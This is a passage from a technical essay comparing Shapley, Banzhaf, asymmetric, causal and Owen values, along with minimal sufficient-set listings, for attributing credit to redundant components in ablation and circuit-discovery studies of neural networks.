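There is also a cheap way to tell OR from AND while keeping Banzhaf values. Wang and Jia cite a result that the Banzhaf values are the slopes of the linear formula that best fits the table when every row counts equally. The best fits are

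- OR: ¼ + ½x₁ + ½x₂
- AND: −¼ + ½x₁ + ½x₂

The slopes are the same but the constants differ, because the average score over the four rows is 3/4 for OR and 1/4 for AND. A researcher who reports that average alongside the Banzhaf values can distinguish the two games. In a larger table, though, the average doesn't show which components are redundant, because it is a single number for the whole network.

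### Many copies

Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ when there are three or more components. Suppose any one of n copies is enough for a score of 1. Adding a copy raises the score only when it joins the empty set, so the copy's value is p₀, the weight given to the empty set, which is 1/n for Shapley and 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for Banzhaf.

| Copies | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each | Banzhaf total |
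|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 5/16 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/512 | 0.02 |

With ten copies, each gets 0.1 under Shapley and about 0.002 under Banzhaf. The Banzhaf value is the chance that the other nine copies are all off and the tenth matters, which is 1 in 512 if a coin flip decides whether each of the nine is intact. This makes the Banzhaf value even worse than the Shapley value at finding large redundant groups, since a component that always adds 0.01 would rank above all ten copies. Ten components that are all needed also score 1/512 each, so a tiny Banzhaf value could mean that a component is one of many substitutes or one of many essential parts.

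In the three-component example, A adds a point to three of the four sets it can join, so its Banzhaf value is 3/4. B1 adds a point only to the set containing A alone, so its value is 1/4, as is B2's. The corresponding Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

The Banzhaf value partly answers the complaint that credit depends on how finely the experimenter divides the network. If B1 and B2 are neurons in one MLP block, the block and A form an AND game, so the block's value is 1/2, which is also the sum of the two neurons' separate values. A block of two components always gets the sum of their values, whatever the table, because when we add up their marginal contributions, the scores with just one of them intact cancel out, leaving the effect of switching on both. The sum can differ from the block's value when there are three components. Three copies of B get 1/8 each, or 3/8 in total, while a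 block containing all three still gets 1/2. A's value also still depends on the division, rising from 1/2 with one B to 3/4 with two and 7/8 with three.

### The price of giving up efficiency

Banzhaf values add up to 1.25 in the three-component example and to 0.02 for ten copies, though the behaviour is worth 1 point in both, so a component's value is not its share of the behaviour. Kwon and Zou (2021) argue in *Beta Shapley* that this hardly matters in machine learning, because multiplying all scores by a positive constant changes their sum but not their order. That seems right for a ranking, but not for further calculations like those of Saurez and colleagues, which need shares that add up to the behaviour's total worth.

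Dividing each Banzhaf value by the sum of all the Banzhaf values and multiplying by v(N) − v(∅) makes the scores add up correctly. Each of the ten copies then gets 0.1, as under Shapley, and the scores in the three-component example become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

However, normalising breaks linearity, because the total it divides by differs from table to table. Suppose one prompt has the three-component table and another has one in which any of A, B1 and B2 is enough. A's normalised scores are 0.6 and 1/3, which average to about 0.47. If we average the two tables first, A's normalised score is 0.5. A researcher would have to choose between these procedures, whereas with Shapley values or raw Banzhaf values both give the same answer.

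Banzhaf values cannot be normalised when their total is zero. This happens, for example, with three components and a score that is 1 when an odd number of them are intact and 0 otherwise. Adding a component raises the score by 1 for two of the four sets it can join and lowers it by 1 for the other two, so every Banzhaf value is zero. The Shapley values are 1/3 each, because the two sets where adding the component lowers the score are the same size and share a weight of 1/3, while the other two sets have a weight of 1/3 each.

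### Tilting the weights

If symmetric weights can't tell OR from AND, one might try lopsided ones. Kwon and Zou's Beta Shapley does this with two parameters, α and β, which set the rule for picking t. Beta(1, 1) is the Shapley value. Raising α shifts weight to small sets, and raising β shifts it to large ones, until the score approaches the leave-one-out effect. With two components their formula reduces to

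p₀ = α/(α + β) and p₁ = β/(α + β)

Beta(16, 1) therefore gives each component 0.94 in the OR game and 0.06 in the AND game, and Beta(1, 16) gives the reverse. The ratio between the two values grows with the number of components. Under Beta(16, 1), each of ten interchangeable copies gets 0.64, while each of ten essential components gets about one two-millionth. So a semivalue weighted to reveal redundant components can give almost no credit to components that are all essential.

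A high score doesn't prove redundancy either. An OR component scores 0.8 under Beta(4, 1), but so does a component that always adds 0.8 on its own. In a two-component table, scores under two different tilts would distinguish these cases, since they give two equations for the two unknown effects, but reporting the standalone and leave-one-out effects directly is simpler.

The three-component example shows a deeper difficulty.

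| Weighting | A | B1 and B2, each |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone effect | 0 | 0 |
| Beta(16, 1) | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Shapley | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Banzhaf | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Beta(1, 16) | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 0 |

Tilting the weights in either direction lowers B1's score. B1 matters only when it joins exactly one other component, A, so its score is half of p₁, and both tilts take weight away from p₁. In the dual, B1 and B2 together can replace A, and B1 matters only when it joins exactly one other component, B2. Its score is therefore the same in both tables under every semivalue, and only A's score differs between them.

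Giving more weight to small sets therefore assumes that a redundant component can show its effect when few other components are present. This is true in a bare OR game but doubtful in a language model, where a late attention head usually needs earlier components to supply its input. Every semivalue also obeys symmetry, so B1 and B2 get equal credit whatever the weights.

Kwon and Zou favored small sets for a different reason. In data valuation, one more example makes little difference to a model that already has many, so marginal contributions to large sets are mostly noise. They flipped the labels of 10% of the examples in small training sets and tried to identify those examples by their low scores. Across 15 datasets, Beta(16, 1) achieved an average F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.458, against 0.411 for the Shapley value and 0.178 for leave-one-out.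 However, the Shapley value did best at the related task of choosing which examples to remove from a full training set.

For input features, Kwon and Zou (2022) found in *WeightedSHAP* that the opposite weighting can work better. They simulated a linear model with 100 correlated features and tested each ranking by revealing the features from the top down and summing the distance between the model's prediction and its final value at each step. The total was 1.65 for the Shapley ranking and 1.49 for leave-one-out. But leave-one-out effects were also the hardest to estimate accurately, so Kwon and Zou proposed trying a range of weightings and keeping whichever does best on a criterion the user chooses. This method reduced the total to 0.77.

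WeightedSHAP can't do worse than the Shapley value on the chosen criterion, because the Shapley weights are among its candidates. Doing better on that criterion is therefore weak evidence that its weights are right more generally, and Kwon and Zou say that there is no agreed metric for judging attributions. Their criterion also favors rankings that recover the prediction quickly, which is a different goal from describing how components work together. A ranking that puts one of two redundant features near the top and the other near the bottom would do well, but a semivalue can produce that ranking only by breaking a tie. WeightedSHAP also chooses its weights separately for each prediction, so if it were applied to ablation, it could score the same head by different rules on different prompts.

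### The argument from noise

The best-known argument for the Banzhaf value in machine learning is about random error. Training a neural network involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy. Wang and Jia asked how much error in the table each semivalue can tolerate before it ranks two data points in the wrong order. They considered pairs in which one point is better on average than the other, by at least a fixed margin, at every set size. The safety margin is the size of the smallest change to the table that could reverse the ranking of such a pair.

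They proved that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any semivalue. By their formulas, with ten data points, the Shapley value's margin is about 5.8 times that of leave-one-out, and the Banzhaf value's is 16 times. Intuitively, an adversary would put the errors in the rows with the most weight, and the Banzhaf value has none because it weights all sets equally.

To test whether this matters in practice, Wang and Jia scored 20 images from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, five of them mislabelled. They repeated the procedure five times, changing only the random seed for training. Across runs, the rank correlation between the scores averaged 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. Results were more mixed when they used the scores to find mislabelled examples, with the Banzhaf value coming first in six of 13 datasets. They acknowledge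 that their guarantee covers the worst case, which may be too pessimistic when the source of the noise is known.

This is a good reason to prefer Banzhaf values when scores are noisy, but it has little to do with mechanism. An OR table measured without error still gives each component 1/2. Ablation experiments also have a different kind of noise. They don't retrain the network, so a second run with the same prompts and replacement values gives the same score, and the noise comes mainly from the choice of prompts and replacements. The safety margin also doesn't protect the ranking of a perfectly redundant pair. Every semivalue gives the two components equal scores, so there is no correct order to preserve, and any noise will put one of them ahead.

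### Estimating and choosing semivalues

Another practical advantage of the Banzhaf value is that every run of the network can help to estimate every component's value. A researcher can flip a coin for each component to decide whether to ablate it, run the network, and repeat. Component i's estimated value is the average score in the runs where it was intact minus the average in the runs where it was ablated. Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue has an estimator of this simple form.

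However, the coin flips determine which networks the experimenter studies. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, a given head will nearly always be tested with between 50 and 95 of the other 143 intact. Fewer than one run in 100,000 would leave more than 100 of them intact, whereas the Shapley value puts about 30% of its weight on such sets. The concern that Shapley values depend on heavily damaged networks therefore applies more strongly to Banzhaf values, at least for a model of this size. The coin-flip runs would also provide almost no information about what a head does when only one or two others are missing, which is where a researcher would look for a backup.

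Once the ablation table is complete, trying several semivalues takes little extra computation. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that switching semivalues requires new weights but no new runs, and that it changes which axioms the scores satisfy and therefore what they mean. The title of *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) criticizes this freedom. A researcher who tries many weightings and reports only one could use the same ablation table to support quite different rankings.

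When a table is too large to complete, the values have to be estimated from some of its rows. In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that many existing estimators have the same main source of error, which depends on the surrogate and on which rows the experimenter samples. The surrogate is an easily computed approximation to the table, which the estimator uses explicitly or implicitly. Their method, EASE, fits a surrogate to a first batch of rows, uses the surrogate's errors to decide which rows to sample next, and then corrects the surrogate's answer with the new scores. In their experiments, EASE was more accurate than existing estimators for the same number of runs.

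Liu and colleagues mention model components as one possible application. The simplest surrogate they describe is additive, which assumes that each component always contributes the same amount. Redundancy violates that assumption, so the sampled rows have to correct for the overlap between B1 and B2. As in the worm experiments, correcting for it well requires rows where both substitutes are missing.

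## Should one redundant component be credited before the other?

Since every semivalue gives B1 and B2 equal credit, a researcher who wants to credit one of them more has to favour some orders of restoration over others. Frye and colleagues define the asymmetric Shapley value as

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [ v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ) ]

This is the Shapley formula with a weight w(π) on each order π in place of 1/n!. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. In the OR game, the component that comes first gets the full credit of 1. If component 1 comes first with probability w, it gets w and component 2 gets 1 − w.

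### What a single order shows

Efficiency, linearity and the null-player rule hold for any choice of weights on the orders. In *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018) prove that every efficient and reasonable linear rule is a mixture of single-order rules. They call a linear rule reasonable if, in any table where restoring components never lowers the score, each component's credit lies between its smallest and largest marginal contributions. A researcher who gives up symmetry but keeps these properties therefore only has to choose the weights on the orders, which the theorem does not determine.

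Fixing one order does have an advantage over averaging. If component 1 always comes first, it gets its standalone effect and component 2 gets whatever remains:

| Game | Component 1 (first) | Component 2 (second) | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| ADDER with total 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| AND | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Unlike the Shapley values, the single-order values differ between the games. But the OR game's result, (1, 0), also occurs when component 2 does nothing. An auditor looking for every component that could produce a dangerous output would clear component 2 in both cases, which would be a mistake in the OR game.

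In the three-component example, putting B1 before B2 and letting A come anywhere leaves three possible orders. A completes the working set in two of them and B1 in the other, so A gets 2/3, B1 gets 1/3 and B2 gets nothing. B1 now gets B2's share as well as its own, but A still gets more than the 1/2 it would get without B2.

### Frye's case for putting causes first

Frye and colleagues wanted sparser explanations, so they proposed a "distal" weighting that allows only orders in which known causes come before their effects. A cause then gets credit for everything it predicts through those effects. A "proximate" weighting allows only the reverse orders, so a cause gets credit only for what its effects leave unexplained.

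In a census model that predicts income with 85% accuracy, putting age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features gave sex the largest Shapley value, about 3% of the accuracy. Its ordinary Shapley value was fairly small. The value rose because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses. The increase therefore reflects what sex predicts in the population and doesn't show that the network relies heavily on the input for sex.

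Another experiment comes closer to pure redundancy. Frye and colleagues trained a network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each divided into 178 time steps. Most seizures last at least 30 seconds, so a seizure either spans the whole recording or is absent from it, and no part is systematically more informative than another. The ordinary Shapley values accordingly varied by less than a factor of ten across the recording. When the time steps had to be added in chronological order, the values fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps.

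The chronological values up to step t add up to the accuracy available from the first t steps, which Frye and colleagues confirmed by training separate models on increasingly long stretches of the signal. But the early steps get the credit because they come first. Since the recordings start at arbitrary moments, adding the steps in reverse order would presumably give most of the credit to the last 25.

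One test for discrimination applied a version of the proximate weighting to two simulated sets of university admissions. In the fair set, men did better (62% got in, against 38% of women) only because the sexes applied to different departments. In the unfair set, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. When department was placed before gender, gender's value was zero in the fair set and positive in the unfair one. Here the order follows from the question, which is whether gender matters once one knows the department.

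### When coming first is a handicap

The distal weighting is based on the assumption that an early place in the order earns a variable credit. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, show that it can also reduce the variable's credit. They measure a variable's contribution by how much it reduces the variance of the prediction error. In a given order, a variable is credited with its own predictive power plus its interaction with the variables before it. When two variables carry overlapping information, the interaction is negative, so the later one gets less credit than it would alone. When they predict more together than the sum of their separate contributions, the interaction is positive and the later one gets all of the surplus.

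Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables and the target is (2X₁ + 2X₂)². The two variables play identical roles, but if X₁ is credited first, it gets 32 of the target's variance of 128 and X₂ gets 96. If the target is instead X₁X₂, the variable credited first gets nothing. The 32 and 96 split also occurs when X₁ is a cause of X₂. If X₂ = X₁ + 2Y, where Y is independent standard normal noise, and the target is (X₁ + X₂)², the root cause X₁ gets 32 and its effect X₂ gets 96, even though distal weighting is meant to favor root causes.

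Kelen and colleagues found a similar pattern in American crime statistics. On its own, the share of residents aged 12 to 29 reduces the variance of the violent crime rate by 7.58%, and the share of men who have never married reduces it by 9.22%. Together they reduce it by 22.70%, more than the sum of the two, even though the shares have a correlation of 0.79. If age is credited first, the never-married share gets the remaining 15.12%, well above its 9.22% alone.

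Their remedy is to restrict the prediction to an additive model, a sum of separate functions of each variable. The pair then reduces the variance by only 10.83%, and marriage gets 3.25% when age comes first. They prove that under this restriction, the predictive powers of independent variables add up, so the order doesn't matter. In the squared-sum example, X₁ and X₂ each get 32, and the other 64 goes to neither. For dependent variables, they prove that the interaction is at most −2 times the covariance between the two variables' parts of the prediction. If those parts tend to rise and fall together, the interaction can't be positive, and an early place is an advantage, as Frye and colleagues intended.

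A negative covariance can still create a large surplus, meaning that two variables explain much more together than separately. Let A and B be independent, with X₁ = 0.1A + B and X₂ = 0.1A − B, and let the target be A. Each variable alone is nearly all noise, yet 5X₁ + 5X₂ equals A exactly. Kelen and colleagues found no cases like this in their datasets. They conclude that asymmetric values generally work well when the causal order is known and such surpluses are small. In mobile-network data with ten groups of variables, for instance, the variables reduced the variance from 93.35 to 41.28, and only 2.80 of that reduction depended on interactions that an additive model can't capture.

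The additive remedy doesn't carry over to ablation. In Kelen and colleagues' data, redundancy comes from correlation between features, which an additive model can still capture. In an ablation table, redundancy is an interaction between switches. The best-fitting linear formula for the OR table, whose slopes are the Banzhaf values, gives both components equal credit whichever comes first, because the fit has discarded the overlap that priority was supposed to assign.

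Coming earlier never reduces a component's credit if its marginal contribution never grows as other components are restored. The OR game meets this condition, but the three-component example does not. If A supplies the information that B1 and B2 use, the distal weighting puts A first, so A gets 0 and B1 and B2 get 1/2 each, even though A is the only component the behaviour can't do without.

### Causal Shapley values

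Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, argue that Shapley values can account for causes without giving up symmetry. They keep all the orders and instead change v(S) to the model's average prediction after someone sets the features in S to their actual values and lets the other features respond. Setting a feature differs from observing it. Seeing someone carry an umbrella is evidence of rain, but handing out umbrellas doesn't cause rain.

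The method also splits each marginal contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the prediction when a feature takes its value and the features not yet set keep their old distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response.

A chain of two features shows how this differs from the alternatives. X₁ has an average of zero, X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, and the model outputs X₂ without reading X₁. On this input, both features equal 1. The average prediction is 0 when neither feature is known and 1 whenever X₂ is known, so there is a total credit of 1 to divide. The methods can therefore disagree only about the prediction when X₁ alone is known.

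The marginal method fills in X₂ independently of X₁, so that row is 0. The conditional method infers from X₁ that X₂ must be 1. The causal method sets X₁ to 1, which makes X₂ 1 as well. These last two methods give 1 for the row, which makes the table an OR.

| Method | Prediction with X₁ alone | Credit of X₁ | Credit of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Causal | 1 | ½ | ½ |
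| Asymmetric, X₁ first | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These results agree with the general formulas of Heskes and colleagues. In their example, the model outputs βX₂, and X₂ equals αX₁ on average. For an input where X₁ = x₁, the causal Shapley value of X₁ is ½αβx₁ and its asymmetric Shapley value is αβx₁. Setting α, β and x₁ to 1 gives ½ and 1. In the causal split, X₁'s half comes entirely from its indirect effect, and X₂'s half entirely from its direct effect. The last row shows the outcome Frye and colleagues wanted.

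The causal and conditional methods give different results when X₁ and X₂ both copy a hidden third variable. Observing X₁ still reveals X₂, so the conditional method gives each 1/2, but the causal method gives X₁ no credit because setting X₁ doesn't change X₂. Frye's method gives no reason to put either first, and its conditional table again gives X₁ half the credit for a prediction X₁ doesn't influence.

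Heskes and colleagues compared the methods on predictions of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., for two days in 2012 with temperatures of about 13°C, which was cool for the October day and mild for the December one. The marginal values gave temperature most of the credit on both days. The asymmetric values emphasised the season, and the causal values credited both season and temperature. They think the causal account is the most natural, but concede that people often blame the root cause in a chain of events, and that only user studies could show which explanation people need. Such studies wouldn't settle how a network works, because they would measure what satisfies an audience.

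### Causal order inside a network

Ablation is already an intervention, because the experimenter sets a component's output and the later components respond to the change. If B1 and B2 work in parallel and neither takes the other's output as input, setting one doesn't change the other, so there is no indirect effect between them to reassign. Causal Shapley values therefore still give each component 1/2 in the OR game, all of it from its direct effect.

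When one component feeds another, the result depends on which components the experimenter sets. Suppose component 1 writes information, component 2 copies it, and the output reads only component 2. Ablating either one destroys the behaviour, so the ablation table is an AND. Heskes's table for the same chain was an OR, because Heskes and colleagues set the features inside the coalition S to their real values and let the rest respond, whereas ablation sets the components outside S to something uninformative. Denoising, which patches healthy values into a corrupted run, is closer to their method. Patching in component 1 also repairs component 2, so either patch is enough to restore the behaviour.

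With component 1 first, the denoising table gives component 1 a value of 1 and component 2 a value of 0, as Frye and colleagues intended. The ablation table reverses these values. A researcher who wanted to credit the earlier component but combined layer order with ordinary ablation would thus give no credit to the source of the information.

Layer order alone is a poor reason to credit one component before another. Two of the IOI name-mover heads, 9.6 and 9.9, are in the same layer, so neither can read the other's output. Head 10.0 is one layer later and could read both outputs. If the three heads were perfectly redundant, each would have a Shapley value of 1/3. Ordering them by layer would give 1/2 to each layer 9 head and nothing to head 10.0, even if head 10.0 did not use their outputs.

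Heskes and colleagues demonstrate the same flaw with a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, X₁ and X₂, is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. They then place X₁ before X₂ in the causal order but give the link between them zero strength, so the data don't change. The asymmetric values still change to 0 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂, while the causal values stay at 1/4 each.

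Crediting the component in the earlier layer first requires evidence that the later component depends on it for the behaviour. An experimenter could ablate head 9.9 and check whether head 10.0's output changes. If it does, head 10.0 might only be acting as a backup for head 9.9, which is a separate reason to credit head 9.9 first.

### Weights instead of a strict order

Someone who has only a mild reason to favour one component can use weights. The weighted Shapley value, which Lee and colleagues build on, fills each order from last place to first, picking each component from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. A larger weight therefore means a later arrival on average. With two components weighted 3 and 1, the heavier one arrives last three times out of four, so it gets 1/4 of the credit in an OR game and 3/4 in an AND game.

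Lee and colleagues' priority-aware Shapley value combines such weights with strict rules about who must precede whom. The probability of an allowed order is proportional to

∏ₜ λ(πₜ) × |Mₜ| / Σ λₖ

Here πₜ is the component in position t, and λ is a component's weight. The sum runs over Mₜ, the set of components among the first t that the rules allow to come last. If all the weights are equal, every allowed order is equally likely.

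In the three-component example, with the rule that B1 precedes B2, equal weights give A 2/3 of the credit and B1 1/3, as before. Doubling A's weight makes the orders A-B1-B2, B1-A-B2 and B1-B2-A occur with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so A's credit rises to 5/6 and B1's falls to 1/6. A heavier weight isn't always a penalty, because here it makes A tend to arrive later, when A contributes more.

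Weights may be useful even when nobody has grounds for giving one component priority. Lee and colleagues recommend "priority sweeping", which means varying one component's weight from very small to very large and tracking how its credit changes. The sweep distinguishes three games, because the credit falls from 1 to 0 in the OR game, rises from 0 to 1 in the AND game, and stays constant in an ADDER game.

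It works less well in the three-component example. If B1 has weight b, the others have weight 1 and there are no strict rules, B1's credit is b/((b + 1)(b + 2)). This is close to zero when b is very small or very large and never exceeds about 0.17, because B1 matters only when it arrives after A and before B2. Lee and colleagues saw similar rises and falls for some features when they varied the weights in the census data.

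Their main application is a simulated market for training data, in which eight providers supply 100 images each. One provider copies its images from two others. Ordinary Shapley values gave the copier too much credit. In the experiment with images of handwritten digits, requiring originals to precede copies could make the copier's value negative. The rule is easy to defend there because there is a record of which image is the original. It is harder to defend for two attention heads that learned the same job during a single training run, because neither was copied from the other.

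The chosen order can greatly change how credit is divided. In an OR game with a strict order, reversing a single link moves all the credit from one component to the other. Lee and colleagues changed the assumed causal graph for the census features one link at a time. Most changes shifted the values by less than 5% overall, but a few had visibly larger effects. The researchers don't regard this sensitivity as a defect, because if two people claim the same discovery, the credit should depend on whether one preceded the other or they worked independently.

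Another way to break the tie is to measure what happens between "off" and "on". Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, object that the equal split of a dividend ignores how the interaction builds up as the inputs change. They divide each input's change into small steps, treat every step as a player, and add up the credit for each input's steps. If each change is a single step, as in on-off ablation, the method returns the equal split.

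Suppose an experimenter could scale each component's output gradually from its ablated value to its intact one, and the score were t₁ + t₂ − t₁²t₂, where t₁ and t₂ run from 0 to 1. If each component can only be fully off or fully on, this is the OR game. As the scaling steps get smaller, component 1's share of the −1 from the last term approaches two thirds and component 2's approaches one third, so their credits approach 1/3 and 2/3. This asymmetry comes from measurements rather than a declared priority, but the measurements are of partly ablated components, which do not occur in normal use.

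### Keeping groups together

Unlike these priority rules, the Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, deals with the problem that copying B changes A's credit. The researcher first sorts the components into groups, then averages over only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another.

With A as one group and B1 and B2 as another, four orders remain: A-B1-B2, A-B2-B1, B1-B2-A and B2-B1-A. A gets the point in the last two, and B1 and B2 get it once each. The Owen values are therefore 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B1 and B2. A's credit is the same as it would be without the copy, and the total credit for B's job is again 1/2.

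This holds for any number of copies, because the members' values add up to their group's Shapley value. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) derives this from an equivalent two-step definition of the Owen value, in which each member's value is its contribution to the group's Shapley value. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) gives a formula for groups of two, in which the scores with only one member present cancel in the sum of the two values. With ten copies of B, A keeps its 1/2 and each copy gets 1/20, compared with 1/110 under the ordinary Shapley value.

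Researchers already use the method where groups are easy to name. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends it for fraud signals from the same channel of evidence, and *Agents that Matter* (2026) applies it to teams of AI agents. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extends it to several levels, passing credit from large regions of an image down to single pixels. A similar hierarchy for a network could run from layers to blocks to neurons.

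The Owen value doesn't show how the members of a group work together. Reversing an order keeps the groups intact, so a table and its dual have the same Owen values, and a redundant pair gets the same credit as a pair in which both members are essential. A researcher can also combine grouping with priority. If B1 and B2 are kept together and B1 always comes first, A and B1 get 1/2 each, as they would if the copy did not exist, and B2 gets nothing.

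The result depends on choosing the right groups, which requires the researcher to already know which components can replace each other. If a researcher puts A and B1 in one group and leaves B2 alone, the values are 3/4 for A, 1/4 for B1 and 0 for B2, even though B1 and B2 are interchangeable in every row of the table. Grouping by layer could easily produce this error, since redundant heads may be in different layers.

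## Is it better to list the minimal sufficient sets?

Weights, priorities and groups all still give one number per component. A researcher could instead report which combinations of components are enough to produce the behaviour. In the three-component example, A and B1 together produce it, as do A and B2, but no single component does. These two pairs are the minimal sufficient sets. A researcher could also list the smallest combinations whose removal stops the behaviour. Ablating A stops it, as does ablating both B1 and B2, so the minimal necessary sets are {A} and {B1, B2}.

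| Table | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal necessary sets | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | {1}, {2} | {1, 2} | ½, ½ |
| AND | {1, 2} | {1}, {2} | ½, ½ |
| Three-component example | {A, B1}, {A, B2} | {A}, {B1, B2} | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ |
| Its dual | {A}, {B1, B2} | {A, B1}, {A, B2} | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ |

A table and its dual have the same Shapley values, but the two lists are swapped in the dual, so anyone who knows which list is which can tell OR from AND.

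Listing the minimal sufficient sets preserves all the information in the table if every score is 0 or 1 and the table is monotone, meaning that restoring a component never destroys the behaviour. The score is then 1 exactly when the intact components include a minimal sufficient set, so two pairs of components can replace the table's eight rows.

### Working out one list from the other

In a monotone table, an experimenter can compute the minimal necessary sets from the minimal sufficient sets, or the reverse, without running the network again. Destroying the behaviour requires ablating at least one member of every minimal sufficient set, because any set left intact would sustain the behaviour. Ablating one member of each is also enough. The minimal necessary sets are therefore the sets that share a member with every minimal sufficient set and would stop doing so if they lost any member.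 Mathematicians call these minimal hitting sets.

In the running example, choosing one component from {A, B1} and one from {A, B2} gives {A}, {A, B2}, {A, B1} or {B1, B2}. We discard {A, B2} and {A, B1} because they contain {A}, which is already enough, leaving {A} and {B1, B2}. Applying the same procedure to these two sets gives back the original pairs. In logical terms, the procedure converts "(A and B1) or (A and B2)" to "A and (B1 or B2)" and back.

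*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traces these lists to several older problems. In the 1950s, logicians looking for the shortest way to write a formula studied its prime implicants, which are the smallest combinations of conditions that make it true. Minimal sufficient sets are the prime implicants of a monotone table. Engineers later used similar lists to diagnose faulty systems.

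### Abductive explanations and the attack on Shapley scores

Researchers in formal explainability have applied the same idea to the input features of classifiers. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose actual values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one such explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

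In a series of papers from 2023, Joao Marques-Silva and co-authors used this definition to attack Shapley values. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists four kinds of error:

- An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value.
- An irrelevant feature gets a larger value than a relevant one.
- A relevant feature gets zero.
- A relevant feature gets zero while an irrelevant one does not.

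*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) compares Shapley values by absolute size, so a large negative value also counts as importance. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in Boolean functions with any number of variables. Someone who trusts the scores may therefore look for the causes of a prediction in the wrong place.

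A model with two on-off inputs is enough to produce the last error on the list, if its output can be any number. Suppose the model outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it outputs 4 if x₂ is 0 and 0 if x₂ is 1. We want to explain the output of 1 for the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1. Knowing x₁ guarantees this output and knowing x₂ does not, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. The usual table for Shapley values contains the average output over the unknown inputs:

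| Known inputs | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 1.5 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 |
| both | 1 |

Learning x₁ first lowers the average by 0.5, while learning it second raises the average by 0.5, so its Shapley value is zero. The irrelevant input x₂ has a Shapley value of −0.5.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that the problem with using Shapley values for explanation is that they average over some sets of features that should not count, whereas every coalition is acceptable in game theory.

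Changing the table while keeping the Shapley formula also repairs the example. Let v(S) be 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. Then x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, prove a general result of this kind for database queries, where the components are facts in the database and the score is 1 if those facts produce the answer. They show that in a monotone yes-or-no table, a component's Shapley or Banzhaf value is zero exactly when it belongs to no minimal sufficient set, which rules out all four errors.

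So the criticism seems to apply mainly to averaging a model's output, and less to the Shapley formula itself. It still matters for ablation, because experimenters usually measure graded scores, which ablation can improve as well as reduce. But when the table is monotone and yes-or-no, relevance is a weaker test than it sounds. In the running example, A, B1 and B2 all pass it, even though only A is indispensable.

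### The circuit that hides B2

Most circuit discovery methods return one set. If that set is {A, B1}, the researcher has a working circuit with no unnecessary components but doesn't know about B2. The obvious next experiment is to ablate B1 in the full network, but the behaviour would persist.

The circuit a researcher finds can depend on the order of the search. A method that prunes one component at a time keeps B2 if it tries to remove B1 first, and B1 if it tries B2 first. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives working backwards from the output as an example of a search order. That search would keep the earlier of two redundant components, much as the asymmetric Shapley value favors the earlier one when it puts earlier components first.

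Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help either. The two pairs in the running example are the same size. If B2 needed a helper, the alternative route would have three components, and a preference for small circuits would always exclude it. Tsui and colleagues give the example of a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its mirrored disks fail, or if either disk fails along with a CPU. The smallest cause is the power supply, but a maintainer who knew only about that would not be prepared for the other three combinations.

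Researchers also mean different things by "minimal". Hadad and colleagues distinguish four notions and illustrate them with a toy network that XORs the outputs of six components. Component 1 outputs x₂, components 2 and 3 output x₁, components 4 and 5 output x₁ XOR x₂, and component 6 always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel out, so the whole network outputs x₂. A circuit works if its output matches the whole network's for every input.

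| Notion | Requirement for a working circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {1, 2, 3} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {2, 4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | {1} |

The circuit {1, 2, 3} shows why testing components one at a time can mislead. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing 2 and 3 together does not, because they only cancel each other out. Reporting only the cardinally minimal circuit, {1}, is misleading in a different way, because it omits the network's four other subset-minimal circuits, which are the pairs that combine 2 or 3 with 4 or 5.

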